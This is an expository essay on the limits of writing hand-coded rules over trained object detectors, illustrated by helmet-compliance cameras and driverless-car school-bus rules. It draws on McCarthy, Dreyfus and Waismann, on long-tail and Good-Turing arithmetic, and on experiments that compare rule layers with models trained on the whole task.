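# Hand-written rules over learned detectors, and the limits of specifying a perception task

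## Detectors, rule layers and specifications

Many systems that act on camera images combine a trained model with hand-written logic. The model finds objects such as people, cars and helmets. The logic draws a conclusion from them or chooses an action, such as stopping a car when a school bus ahead shows flashing lights, or warning a foreman that somebody on a building site isn't wearing a helmet. Programmers add the logic because knowing what an object is rarely determines what to do about it. Computer vision researchers have long asked how much of this missing knowledge people can write down, and the question arises in a different form when a model learns the whole task from examples.

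### What a detector outputs

A *detector* is a trained model that takes an image and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, a label such as "person" or "helmet", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) sorts detectors into two families. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO ("you only look once") series, predict labels and coordinates in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, propose regions of interest and then classify each one, which is slower but usually more accurate.

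Someone has to pick a score threshold below which the system discards a box, and the choice trades false detections against missed objects. *Precision* is the share of reported boxes that are right, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Do and Pham (2026), in *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones*, trained a YOLO model to find helmeted and bare heads. The model balanced precision and recall best at a threshold of 0.444. Precision reached 1.00 only at 0.911, and raising the threshold cannot increase recall.

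The *rule layer* is the hand-written logic that turns the surviving boxes into a judgement, often ignoring their scores. Wójcik, Żarski and colleagues (2021), in *Hard hat wearing detection based on head keypoint localization*, point out that their own rules treat a hard hat that barely clears the threshold the same as one detected with near certainty, so the threshold needs careful tuning. They tried every value from 5% to 99% and chose 79%, 82% and 81% for three versions of their model. The chain is longer in a driverless car. Wörmann and colleagues divide the task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control, with the detector in the perception stage.

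### One rule and the cases that break it

Take this rule for a building site: a worker is protected if a helmet box overlaps the top of the person box. Write *P* for the person box, top(*P*) for its upper quarter and *H* for a helmet box:

$$\text{protected}(P) \iff \text{some } H \text{ satisfies } \text{area}(H \cap \text{top}(P)) > 0$$

The condition on the right is a *predicate*, a yes-or-no condition that a rule tests. It takes almost no computation, a foreman can read it, and it gives the correct answer for an upright worker in plain view.

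If a worker sits on the ground and holds the helmet at chin height to adjust the strap, the helmet overlaps the upper quarter of the person box, and the rule returns "protected" for a bare head. The obvious fix is to require the helmet to be where the head is, so the system must also locate heads. Wójcik and colleagues built this version. Their network outputs people, hard hats and one head point per person. The code then labels the person a wearer if that point falls inside a hard-hat box and a non-wearer otherwise.

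Another way to tighten the geometry is to let a program find the right offsets. Nath and colleagues did this in 2020 with a 10-node decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on where the hat sits relative to the person box. When Wójcik and colleagues fitted a new tree to a larger dataset, it improved average precision by about one point but grew to 485 nodes, too many for a person to read as a rule.

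Locating the head does not rule out a helmet on a shelf behind it. In a flat image, the head point falls inside that helmet's box, and a bareheaded worker passes. Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, in which a distant worker could be counted as wearing a helmet because of the much larger one on someone near the camera, though they did not find it in their results. A limit on relative size would prevent that error but not the one caused by a shelf a metre behind the worker, so the programmer also requires the helmet to move with the person from frame to frame. That check needs tracking, and it cannot distinguish a worn helmet from a shelved one while the worker stands still.

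A cycling helmet raises a different problem because it is in the right position but is the wrong kind of helmet. Fixing this means changing the labels. The detector needs a hard-hat class that excludes other headgear, and somebody has to collect and label examples of that headgear. *Helmet Wearing State Detection Based on Improved Yolov5s* (Zhang, Xiao and Lu, 2022) partly takes this approach. Its dataset has six classes, including "just wearing a hat", having a helmet but not wearing it, and wearing one without the chin strap. Someone still has to list the cases, but that work moves from the programmer to the labeller.

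A rule with only two outcomes labels a person "unprotected" when a beam or door frame hides their head from the camera. Wójcik and colleagues call this a serious oversight in earlier work and add a third outcome, in which a person without a head point stays simply "person". The fix only partly worked. The rule was sound, but it relied on the model's head points, which were least reliable when the head was out of view. The model sometimes placed a head point on people whose heads were hidden, because the training data held few such people (899 of 23,882, by the paper's counts).

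Some conditions are not recorded in the detector's boxes at all. *Head Protection* (2024), an advisory bulletin from the United States regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists several. Workers may wear a helmet back to front only if it carries a mark that permits this. Vented helmets are unsuitable for electrical work. A helmet that has taken a blow must go out of service even when the damage is invisible. What "helmet on head" means therefore depends on a label inside the shell, the job being done and the helmet's history. These are examples of *context*, the surroundings, relations and history that change what a detected object means.

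### Closed settings and open-ended perception

The overlap rule can still be a good rule in a controlled setting. If the camera is at a turnstile where people pass one at a time, facing the lens and wearing company-issued helmets, most of the awkward cases cannot arise. In *Knowledge-Directed Vision*, Draper, Hanson and Riseman (1996) reviewed two decades of hand-built vision systems and traced their relative success to a "small world assumption": few objects, tight constraints on how each may look, and at least the possibility of a complete model of the scene.

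*Open-ended perception* is perception in a setting where nobody can list all the possible situations in advance. A working building site is close to open-ended, and a public road is even more so. *Optimizing Helmet Use Detection in Construction Sites via Fuzzy Logic-Based State Tracking* reports that on building sites, heads are small in the frame, tools and scaffolding hide parts of them, and caps and hoods look like helmets.

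Open settings are difficult mainly because they produce so many different kinds of strange event. Suppose that 5,000 kinds of odd situation each appear in one out of every 100,000 camera views. Each kind is too rare to justify a day of a programmer's time, but together they make up 5% of all views. Kinds of situation that are each rare but together common are called the *long tail*. An *edge case* is a situation from the tail that a rule or a model was not built to handle.

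Learning from data does not solve the problem of rare situations, since they are rare in the data too. Some are missing because, as Wörmann and colleagues note, nobody can go out and film a dataset in which the test car is about to hit another road user. They propose adding simulated scenes, but this helps only with dangers that someone has thought to simulate.

Engineers can also limit the conditions in which a system has to work. Its *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its maker declares it fit to operate. For the helmet camera, that might be daylight, a fixed mounting and people within 20 metres; for a driverless car, it might be certain streets, speeds and weather. A narrow domain makes the task somewhat easier to specify, as it was for the turnstile, but something or someone must notice when the conditions no longer hold. Even within the domain, a car may encounter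 anything people bring onto the streets.

### Three forms of specification

A *specification* is whatever defines what counts as correct for the system. For helmet detection, it exists as a written requirement, as labelled data and as a test score, and these three versions differ.

In the United States, OSHA's construction standard *Head protection* requires protective helmets in areas with "a possible danger of head injury" from impact, falling objects or electricity. The helmet must meet one of three editions of an industry standard, ANSI Z89.1, or the employer must demonstrate that it protects at least as well. Whether an area is dangerous is a judgement about the place, so the overlap rule may raise an alarm for an accountant who is lawfully bareheaded in the site office. A photograph also can't show whether the employer has demonstrated equal protection, because that depends on tests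 and paperwork.

Labelled data replace these clauses with examples, and the labellers' decisions become the requirement. In one public dataset, Pictor-v3, Wójcik and colleagues found people labelled "non-wearer" who were visible only from the waist down. When they relabelled another set of about 7,000 images for their own purposes, they marked almost 4,000 more people in the training set than the original annotators had, probably because those annotators had boxed heads and missed many small figures. *SHEL5K* describes a hard-hat dataset whose "person" class is labelled so poorly that one team trained on only the other two classes.

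A subtler fault is that the examples can fit more than one task. Wójcik and colleagues warn that a model could score well on the data they used by telling workers from civilians, because most of the bareheaded people in it were civilians in ordinary clothes. Two training runs might produce one model that responds to helmets and another that responds to work clothes. The two models would score equally on held-out images but classify a bareheaded bricklayer in opposite ways. *Underspecification* means that one training procedure can return many models that score equally on held-out data but differ elsewhere. Adding logic to the training does not necessarily fix this, because a model may satisfy a rule about helmets while its internal "helmet" variable tracks high-visibility vests. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*.

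The test score compresses everything into a number. Detection scores usually count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area that the two cover together, reaches some minimum, often 0.5. A popular summary for choosing thresholds is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) it equals

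$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 weights false alarms and misses equally. On a building site, a miss is far more serious, because a worker without a helmet can die, while a false alarm only makes a foreman walk over to check. Both helmet studies nevertheless chose or reported thresholds by F1.

The choice of test images matters as much as the formula. Do and Pham report a mean average precision above 97%, measured on a quarter of their 8,289 images that they set aside for testing. The full collection includes 1,254 selfies from one phone, 1,234 of them with a helmet on. The score is good evidence of how the detector performs on similar images, but only weak evidence of how it would perform with a camera on a mast in the rain.

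The *specification gap* is the difference between a specification as written and what its writers wanted. Hand-written rules make the gap easy to find, because a reader can compare a rule with a counterexample. When labels and scores define the task, the gap is usually no smaller, and someone has to search thousands of pictures to find it.

### From scene knowledge to vision-language models

People wrote rules about where objects appear in a picture before usable detectors existed. McKeown and Harvey (1987), in *Automatic Knowledge Acquisition for Aerial Image Interpretation*, recall an early scheme that defined a nose as the thing above the mouth and between the eyes. Their own system, SPAM, interpreted aerial photographs of airports with more than 500 hand-written rules. The largest group, 263 rules, checked pairs of objects for consistency, and McKeown and Harvey expected this group to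 grow the most. Changing the rules "often generated unforeseen interactions", and a rebuilt version gave mixed results on airports beyond the original three. The rules in a version for suburbs described a house as covering roughly 50 to 150 square metres and standing within half a radian (about 29 degrees) of parallel to a road.

Draper and colleagues report a similar experience with VISIONS, a system for interpreting outdoor scenes that its makers refined for eleven years from 1978. One knowledge base of about twenty objects took one person a month and a half to build. The system modelled houses as having windows and windows as having shutters. When the team came across a picture of a house without shutters, they loosened the definition, but every loosening let in more false matches. Draper and colleagues blamed immature algorithms for finding edges and depth, which they thought newer methods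 had largely fixed, and the unsolved problem of deciding which procedure to run when. They did not conclude that written knowledge was hopeless. Better low-level algorithms alone would not have been enough, though. McKeown and Harvey gave SPAM regions that a person had outlined by hand, which removed the low-level errors, and still found that interpretation needed a great deal of further knowledge.

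Learned detectors then improved the perception step. In 2018 a team led by Fang used Faster R-CNN to check for hard hats in distant surveillance footage. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) credits this work with establishing the approach. Later systems are still less accurate in changing light, behind obstructions and where workers cluster. Once detectors produced reliable bounding boxes, programmers wrote short rules over them, as in the helmet example. Others trained the detector to output "wearer" and "non-wearer" directly, so the model also had to learn the relation between hat and head.

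The last step removes the rule layer. An *end-to-end model* is one trained network that maps sensor input to the final output, with no hand-written logic between. The idea goes back at least to 1993, when Pomerleau published work on producing actions directly from streams of images. In 1996 Draper and colleagues cited that work and objected that many such systems built no detailed symbolic description of the scene. A *vision-language model*, a large model trained on images and text that can answer questions about a scene, partly meets this objection because it can state its reasons in words. *AVA-VLM* (2026) presents one that examines a crop of the image when the full view is unclear, then outputs a box and a reason, for example that the worker in the middle has no hard hat. The written requirement also returns, as input to the model. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using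 Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests two small open models on a one-line safety rule about basic protective equipment, using ten different prompts. The rule again defines what counts as correct, but the model has to interpret what it covers.

### The question under test

How far can hand-written rules over a detector cover an open world, and how much of the trouble remains when a model learns the whole task instead? The overlap rule might fail to determine who is protected but still be useful as a *runtime monitor*, a check that flags or blocks a model's outputs in use when they break a rule.

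A theoretical argument can show that a finite list must omit some cases, but not how often those cases occur or whether they matter. Controlled experiments can provide those counts by running the rules and a trained model on the same images and comparing their errors. However, the comparison covers only the kinds of cases in the test set, which someone had to choose.

Crash investigations and recalls cover situations that no experimenter chose, often in enough detail to trace a failure to a particular component or a missing instruction. Because they start from failures, they provide little information about how often a system handled similar situations well. Fleet data can provide this, but they come mostly from the companies concerned, which decide what to publish and tend to change the model, the rules and the sensors together. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change.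 Developers' own accounts of what they replaced help with this, though their motives also call for caution. Of these sources, only interviews with engineers show how they try to write a requirement for "pedestrian" or "protected", and where they give up.

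## Arguments that no list of rules covers an open world

Long before anyone wrote rules over a trained detector, computer scientists and philosophers had argued that written rules can't cover every case. John McCarthy worried about the number of conditions a rule needs, Hubert Dreyfus about how anybody knows that a rule applies, and Friedrich Waismann about the words in the rule. Their arguments don't include failure rates, but simple arithmetic on detector errors and rare events can provide estimates, which depend heavily on the assumptions.

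### The qualification problem

In 1960 McCarthy proposed a program that would store common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic and choose actions by deducing what it should do. But a programmer who tries to state in full when an action will succeed needs "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications". In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy calls this the *qualification problem*. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A programmer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and readers will still think of more.

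The rule "stop if a school bus ahead shows flashing red lights" also has exceptions. The bus may be on the far side of a central barrier, or on the back of a recovery truck. A police officer may be waving traffic past it. Stopping at once may leave the car on a railway crossing. Each exception is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, but nothing in the longer rule shows whether others are missing.

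McCarthy also uses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagines a listener who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told that there is no bridge, the listener proposes a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

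The trouble comes from a property of standard logic called monotonicity: adding facts never removes a conclusion. In symbols, if a set of facts *A* proves *q*, and *B* contains everything in *A*, then *B* proves *q* too:

$$A \vdash q \ \text{ and } \ A \subseteq B \ \Rightarrow\ B \vdash q$$

If "school bus, flashing lights" is enough to prove "stop", it still proves "stop" after the program detects the police officer. The programmer therefore has to write every exception into the rule's conditions in advance.

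McCarthy's claim is about what people can write in practice, and he supports it with examples rather than a proof. Some of the missing conditions, such as the absence of a sea monster, will never matter. The problem is serious for a car only if the unwritten exceptions are frequent or harmful enough.

### How anyone knows that a rule applies

Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that even a complete list of conditions would not be enough. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he argued that every rule describing human behaviour contains an unspoken "everything else being equal", and that any attempt to spell this out starts a regress.

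He takes his example from a children's story that Eugene Charniak used in the early 1970s as a student of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and will make her "take it back". To work out that "it" means the new kite, a program needs a rule such as "a person who has an object doesn't want another one". That rule fails for cookies and marbles, so the programmer lists them as exceptions. But one cookie is plenty if it is three feet wide, and a thousand marbles are too many for most children. Those exceptions have exceptions too, such as a child who is mad about marbles. The story won't mention any of this, because its readers already know it.

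The regress of exceptions need not mean a high error rate. Suppose the basic rule is wrong in a tenth of cases, its list of exceptions is wrong in a tenth of those, and so on. If a programmer stops after two levels of exceptions, the rules are right 99.9% of the time. The regress matters in practice when each level removes only a small share of the remaining errors, or when the remaining cases are the dangerous ones.

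Dreyfus's other argument is that recognising a situation by rules is circular. A program has to pick out the relevant features from an indefinite number of possible ones, but which features are relevant depends on what kind of situation it is in. In his words, "relevance presupposes similarity and similarity presupposes relevance". He asks whether a room with well-dressed babies and new toys is more like a birthday party or a beauty contest. A program with a perfect set of rules for each would still have to choose which set to apply.

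Engineers avoid the circle by fixing the list of features in advance, which Dreyfus recognises as the alternative. But the rules then cannot use anything outside the detector's classes, such as whether a helmet has taken a blow.

Asking experts doesn't easily fill the gap. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus*, describes a novice driver who changes gear when the speedometer reads 10. A slightly better driver changes up when the engine is straining, which is harder to define and has exceptions that depend on the situation. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, report that attempts to extract an expert's theory of a field are "extremely frustrating", because experts are rarely aware of using one. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that experts who can state their rules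 still cannot explain how they tell when a rule is relevant, a version of the argument that closely fits the rule layer.

A trained detector answers part of this objection. *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a set of class notes, gives a regress argument credited to Wittgenstein. A rule for recognising plants mentions leaves and bark, which need their own rules, and so on until one reaches things that a person simply recognises. The notes then raise the possibility that plants are already among those things. A detector works roughly this way, since it learns "helmet" from examples without anyone defining a brim. The problem returns in the rules written over the detector, because someone must still decide which helmets, people and surroundings matter.

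Dreyfus wrote that nobody had proved that AI based on facts and rules was impossible, and that only further research could settle whether the circle was an obstacle in principle. Dreyfus and Dreyfus likewise concede that experts might be using a theory unconsciously, though they find this implausible. Current language models can follow stories like Charniak's although nobody gave them a rule about presents. That fits Dreyfus's view of rules, but it counts against any wider claim that a computer cannot pick out what is relevant.

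### Open texture

McCarthy and Dreyfus mostly take the words in a rule for granted, but the philosopher Waismann questioned them in 1945. As *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines his idea, a predicate *P* has *open texture* if there could be an object for which neither the established use of *P* nor any non-linguistic fact settles whether *P* applies.

Waismann imagined checking that there is a cat in the next room. He sees one, strokes it and hears it purr, but later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Existing usage doesn't settle whether it is a cat with odd properties or a new species. He called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." "Tall" is vague, and people can fix that by agreeing on a height, such as 1.835 metres. They can't do the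 same for the open texture of "cat" because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives a more realistic example, which Shapiro and Roberts quote. The word "mother" was clear until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. The word "driver" has become unclear in a similar way. For a century, the same person nearly always sat at the wheel, controlled the car and was answerable for its movements.

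One objection to Waismann's claim is that some words, such as "gold", refer to natural kinds whose boundaries science can discover. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke are the usual sources for this view, and Shapiro and Roberts take no side on it. It offers little help to a perception system, because "school bus", "helmet" and "pedestrian" are words for artefacts and roles. No chemical test will settle whether a retired school bus converted into a camper is still a school bus. Shapiro and Roberts find Waismann's claim intuitively right for artefact words such as "car".

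Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart used the example to argue that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones.

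Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that local people want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Schauer notes that Fuller would have had little quarrel with the penumbra. Fuller objected to the core because he held that nobody can tell what falls under a rule without asking what the rule is for. Even if a detector correctly labeled the truck a vehicle with a score of 0.99, the label would not help decide whether the rule should exclude it.

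Using past cases instead of a definition leaves the same difficulty. The Pomona College course notes *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) describe judges who look for what earlier "vehicles" had in common. They might settle on four wheels, use on land and the ability to carry a person. By that test a wheelchair is a vehicle and a helicopter is not. A model can make the same kind of mistake when its labelled examples fit more than one task.

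According to the same notes, Hart replied that his critics exaggerated. Some applications of a law are unclear, but most are clear, which is why people can usually follow the law. Likewise, most cats and buses are easy to classify, though some are not. Shapiro and Roberts point out that communities can also settle a hard case once they meet it, by ruling one way or the other or by coining a new term. A legislature can take its time over this, but a car that meets the yellow camper has a second or two to treat it as a school bus or not, so a later ruling can help only the cars that come after it.

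### How predicate errors compound

Even where the words are clear and the rule is complete, the system still has to evaluate each condition from camera images. Suppose the school bus rule has five predicates: the object ahead is a bus, it is a school bus, it has stopped, its red lights are flashing, and no barrier separates its side of the road from the car's. The car stops if all five are true. If the system judges each predicate correctly 95% of the time, and an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all five are right is

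$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

In about 23 of every 100 scenes where the car should stop, at least one predicate comes out false and the rule does not fire. To get all five predicates right 99% of the time, the system would need about 99.8% accuracy on each.

The rule causes fewer needless stops. If the lights are off and the other four conditions hold, it fires wrongly only when the system misjudges the lights and gets everything else right, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4%. Joining conditions with "and" therefore produces many more missed stops than needless ones, even though missed stops are worse because they can endanger children.

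In practice, errors are rarely independent, because fog or low sun can make several predicates wrong at once. If each of five predicates is right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right lies between 75%, if no two errors ever occur in the same scene, and 95%, if the errors always occur together. When errors tend to occur together, as they usually do, all five predicates are right more often than if errors were independent, but the failures are concentrated in certain scenes. Suppose 90% of scenes are clear, with each predicate right 99% of the time, and 10% are foggy, with each right 59% of the time. Each predicate is still right 95% of the time on average. If errors are independent within each kind of scene, all five predicates are right in 86% of scenes overall but in only 7% of the foggy ones.

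Correlated errors make a backup less useful. Two cameras that each miss the flashing lights in 5% of scenes will both miss them in 0.25% of scenes if their errors are independent, but could both miss them in up to 5% if the same low sun dazzles both.

Compounding also affects whether adding an exception improves a rule. Suppose a rule fails only when a police officer is directing traffic, which happens in one case per thousand. The programmer adds a predicate that detects such officers and is right 95% of the time, whether or not one is present. In a million cases, the new clause corrects 950 of the 1,000 errors but wrongly applies the exception in 49,950 ordinary cases. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the clause helps only when its false alarm rate is below about 0.1%. At a 5% false alarm rate, it helps only if ignoring a real officer is more than fifty times as bad as obeying an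 imaginary one. A rule over a detector can therefore start to lose accuracy after a single added clause, before it grows too long to apply, as McCarthy's rowboat rule did.

### How much of the long tail a list can cover

How many situations would the rules have to cover? Suppose that a road system produces 100,000 types of situation, and that the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common type then occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow roughly this pattern. If a programmer writes a perfect rule for each of the *k* most common types, the rules cover this share of all occurrences:

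$$\text{coverage}(k) = \frac{H_k}{H_{100{,}000}}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}$$

Since *H*₁₀₀ is about 5.19 and *H*₁₀₀,₀₀₀ about 12.09, the first 100 rules cover 43% of occurrences. The first 1,000 cover 62%, and the first 10,000 cover 81%. Each tenfold increase in rules adds about 19 percentage points, so each extra point takes more rules than the last. Reaching 90% takes about 30,000 rules, and reaching 99% takes more than 88,000. The 90,000 rarest types make up 19% of occurrences, but each one accounts for only about one occurrence in 470,000 on average.

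These results depend almost entirely on how quickly the frequencies fall. The table compares the assumption above with a flatter and a steeper curve, again for 100,000 types.

| Rules for the most common types | Frequency ∝ 1/√rank | Frequency ∝ 1/rank | Frequency ∝ 1/rank^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 43% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 62% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 81% | 99.5% |

A few hundred rules would be enough for many purposes if the steepest curve is correct, but writing rules would be hopeless if the flattest one is. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one curve over another, so choosing between them requires counts from real roads or building sites.

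The calculation also assumes one rule per type, which understates what rules can cover. "Don't drive into anything solid" covers mattresses and cows without naming them. A good general rule may replace thousands of narrow ones, but it depends on a harder predicate, since the system must tell a solid object from a plastic bag or a cloud of steam. Having a rule is also not enough if the system misjudges its predicates, so coverage must be multiplied by accuracy. If 10,000 rules cover 81% of occurrences, and each rule needs five predicates that are each judged correctly 95% of the time, the system has a rule and judges all its predicates correctly in about 63% of cases.

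### Estimating the chance of something new

Nobody knows the true number of types or their frequencies, but a record of past cases can be used to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a type not yet seen. This *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

The derivation is short. Let type *i* have a fixed but unknown probability *pᵢ*, and let there be *n* independent observations. The chance that type *i* never appears is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Write *Mₙ* for the total probability of all the types still unseen after *n* observations. Its average value is

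$$E[M_n] = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^n$$

The chance that type *i* appears exactly once is *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, because the single appearance can fall at any of *n* places. If *N*₁ is the number of types seen once, then

$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^{n-1} = E[M_{n-1}]$$

So, on average, *N*₁/*n* equals the chance of something new after *n* − 1 observations and overstates the chance after *n* observations by at most 1/*n*, which is negligible for a long record. Informally, if we pick one of the *n* cases at random and treat it as the last to arrive, it was new on arrival only if its type appears nowhere else in the record. The chance of picking such a case is *N*₁/*n*.

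Suppose a safety manager sorts 2,000 false alarms from a helmet camera by cause. A few causes, such as hoods and hard shadows, account for most of them, but 40 causes appear only once. The estimated chance that the next alarm has a cause not on her list is 40/2,000, or 2%, so she should expect about ten such alarms among the next 500. With only 40 single cases, chance alone could easily move the estimate by half a percentage point.

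The method assumes that cases are independent draws from a world that does not change. Twenty alarms from one windy afternoon are not independent. If a rare cause repeats that afternoon, it no longer counts as a single case, so the estimate comes out too low. A new scooter model or the first snow of winter violates the assumption that the world does not change.

The estimate also requires someone to sort the cases into types, which raises the problem of open texture again. If the manager files every strange hat under "other headgear", the single cases disappear and the estimate falls to near zero. If she treats every alarm as unique, it rises to 100%. The record must also be accurate, but when a system mistakes something new for something familiar, the mistake is logged as another familiar case.

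For the 100,000 types above, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the formula gives about a 35% chance that the next case is of an unseen type after 10,000 observations. The chance falls to 17% after 100,000 observations and 2.4% after a million. A general rule may still handle an unseen type correctly, and so may a trained model. However, Dreyfus and Dreyfus observed in 1992 that networks that agree on every training case can disagree completely on new ones, which is a form of underspecification.

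### Default rules and weighted rules

McCarthy's own reply to the qualification problem was to let a program jump to conclusions. The programmer writes that an action works unless something prevents it, and lists the things that can prevent it separately. For a car about to pass a stopped bus in situation *s*, such a default rule might read

$$\big(\forall z\ \neg\,\text{prevents}(z, \text{pass}, s)\big) \Rightarrow \text{safe}(\text{pass}, s)$$

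In words, if no *z* prevents passing, then passing is safe. *Circumscription* is McCarthy's method for deciding whether that condition holds. Among the situations consistent with the known facts, the program considers only those in which as few things as possible prevent the action. If the facts include no obstacle, the program concludes that there is none. If a child at the kerb is then added to the facts, it withdraws the conclusion, which standard logic does not allow. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1984) developed a version that minimises how many aspects of a situation count as abnormal.

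Defaults make rules much easier to write and extend, because a programmer can add an exception without touching the main rule, but they don't make the list of exceptions complete. McCarthy says that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. By convention, a puzzle mentions everything that matters, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". The conjecture is risky when the rules run on a detector's output, because the only facts the program has are the detected boxes. If the detector misses a child at the kerb, the program concludes that nobody is there. If the detector has no class for cables, the program concludes that there is no fallen power cable, even when there is one.

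A second approach gives conditions weights or probabilities, so that one doubtful predicate doesn't decide the outcome. In the simplest version, the car stops if at least four of the five school bus predicates come out true. The chance of missing a necessary stop then falls from 23% to about 2%. But when a school bus is parked with its lights off, the other four conditions still hold. The rule that requires all five predicates stops the car wrongly in about 4% of such scenes, and the rule that requires four does so in about 82%. Giving the flashing lights more weight would reduce the needless stops, but it would also make the decision depend more on that one predicate. Weights are still a clear improvement on a rule layer that discards the detector's scores, especially if somebody fits them to data and sets the threshold according to how serious each mistake is.

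McCarthy doubted that probabilities solve the deeper problem. People settle on the normal reading of the river puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so those possibilities aren't among the outcomes they assign probabilities to. He thought the same applied to fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. The Good-Turing estimate is a partial answer because it lets an engineer reserve a probability of, say, 2% for "something not on the list". That figure can justify driving more slowly in general, but it can't be used to work out how the car should respond to the particular thing in front of it.

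### Safe fallback and restricted domains

If the list can't be complete, the system could stop or call a person whenever no rule fits. This works well for the helmet camera, since a foreman can walk over and look. It is harder for a car, because a sudden stop on a motorway is dangerous and a remote helper needs time to understand the scene.

A fallback also depends on the system detecting that a case is new, and the rule layer may still give an answer in a new situation. The yellow camper satisfies most of the predicates for a school bus, so a rule may fire confidently and keep the fallback from starting. This is a practical form of Dreyfus's circle, because the system needs a measure of likeness to judge that a scene is unlike the known ones, and that measure may ignore the feature that makes the scene different. Communications of the ACM claims that a neural network cannot detect that its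 context has changed. That is too strong as a general claim, because engineers can build checks that flag some unfamiliar inputs, though these checks also make errors.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 encounters are of new types, and a novelty check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. The check catches 180 new cases, misses 20, and flags 490 familiar ones. If each flag triggers a fallback stop, nearly three quarters of the stops are needless. Making the check less sensitive would reduce the needless stops but miss more new cases. The missed cases are the main concern because the system treats them as routine. Safety standards for cars therefore consider unidentified hazards as well as known ones.

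Restricting the domain shortens the tail of rare situations. If the operational design domain reduces 100,000 types of situation to 1,000, with frequencies still proportional to 1/rank, the first 100 rules cover 69% of occurrences instead of 43%, and writing a complete list becomes realistic. McCarthy thought it would be "cheating" to add to the puzzle that there is no bridge and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but an engineer can impose such restrictions on the real environment, for example by installing a turnstile.

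Restricting a system to a domain works as long as something enforces the restriction. The terms that define the domain, such as "light rain" or "urban street", are predicates too, with their own errors and borderline cases. A camera fixed above a turnstile seldom leaves its domain unless somebody moves it, but a car can leave its domain within a minute if fog comes down or a burst water main floods the street.

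## Experiments comparing rules over detectors with models trained on the whole task

A fair test of the rule layer would give two systems the same images and the same question, and change only how each one gets from objects to a conclusion. Most published comparisons also change the training data, the inputs or the scoring method, so it is often hard to establish why one design won.

### Hats, vests and gloves

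In *Real-time Detection of Personal-Protective-Equipment (PPE)*, Nath, Behzadan and Paal compared three ways of checking whether a worker is wearing a hard hat and a high-visibility vest. All three sort workers into four classes: neither item, hat only, vest only, or both. In the first, a YOLO detector finds workers, hats and vests separately, and a small classifier then assigns each worker to a class. The second trains one YOLO network to output the four classes directly. In the third, a detector finds only the workers, and another network classifies a cropped image of each one.

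The second design performed best, with a mean average precision of 72.3%. This metric averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall for each class, then averages the results across classes. The dataset held 1,472 photographs, roughly half crowd-sourced and half from the web, showing 4,726 workers.

The decision step in the first design was a trained decision tree or neural network, so the experiment did not test hand-written rules, although the result is often read as a defeat for them. The result does count against using boxes as the only evidence. A hat box looks much the same whether the hat is on a head or held beside it, while the single network takes the pixels as input and can learn the difference. The first design also has more ways to fail, because if the detector misses a hat, the right class is hard to recover even with a good decision step.

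The single network needs many more classes as items of equipment are added, though the problem is barely noticeable with two items. With *k* items there are 2ᵏ combinations, so a site that also checks gloves, goggles and harnesses would need 2⁵ = 32 classes of worker, while separate detection would need six classes. Dividing 4,726 workers among 32 classes would leave an average of about 148 per class, and a rare combination such as "harness but no hat" would have far fewer. A network that gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each item avoids this growth in classes, but it still needs examples of workers wearing some items without the others.

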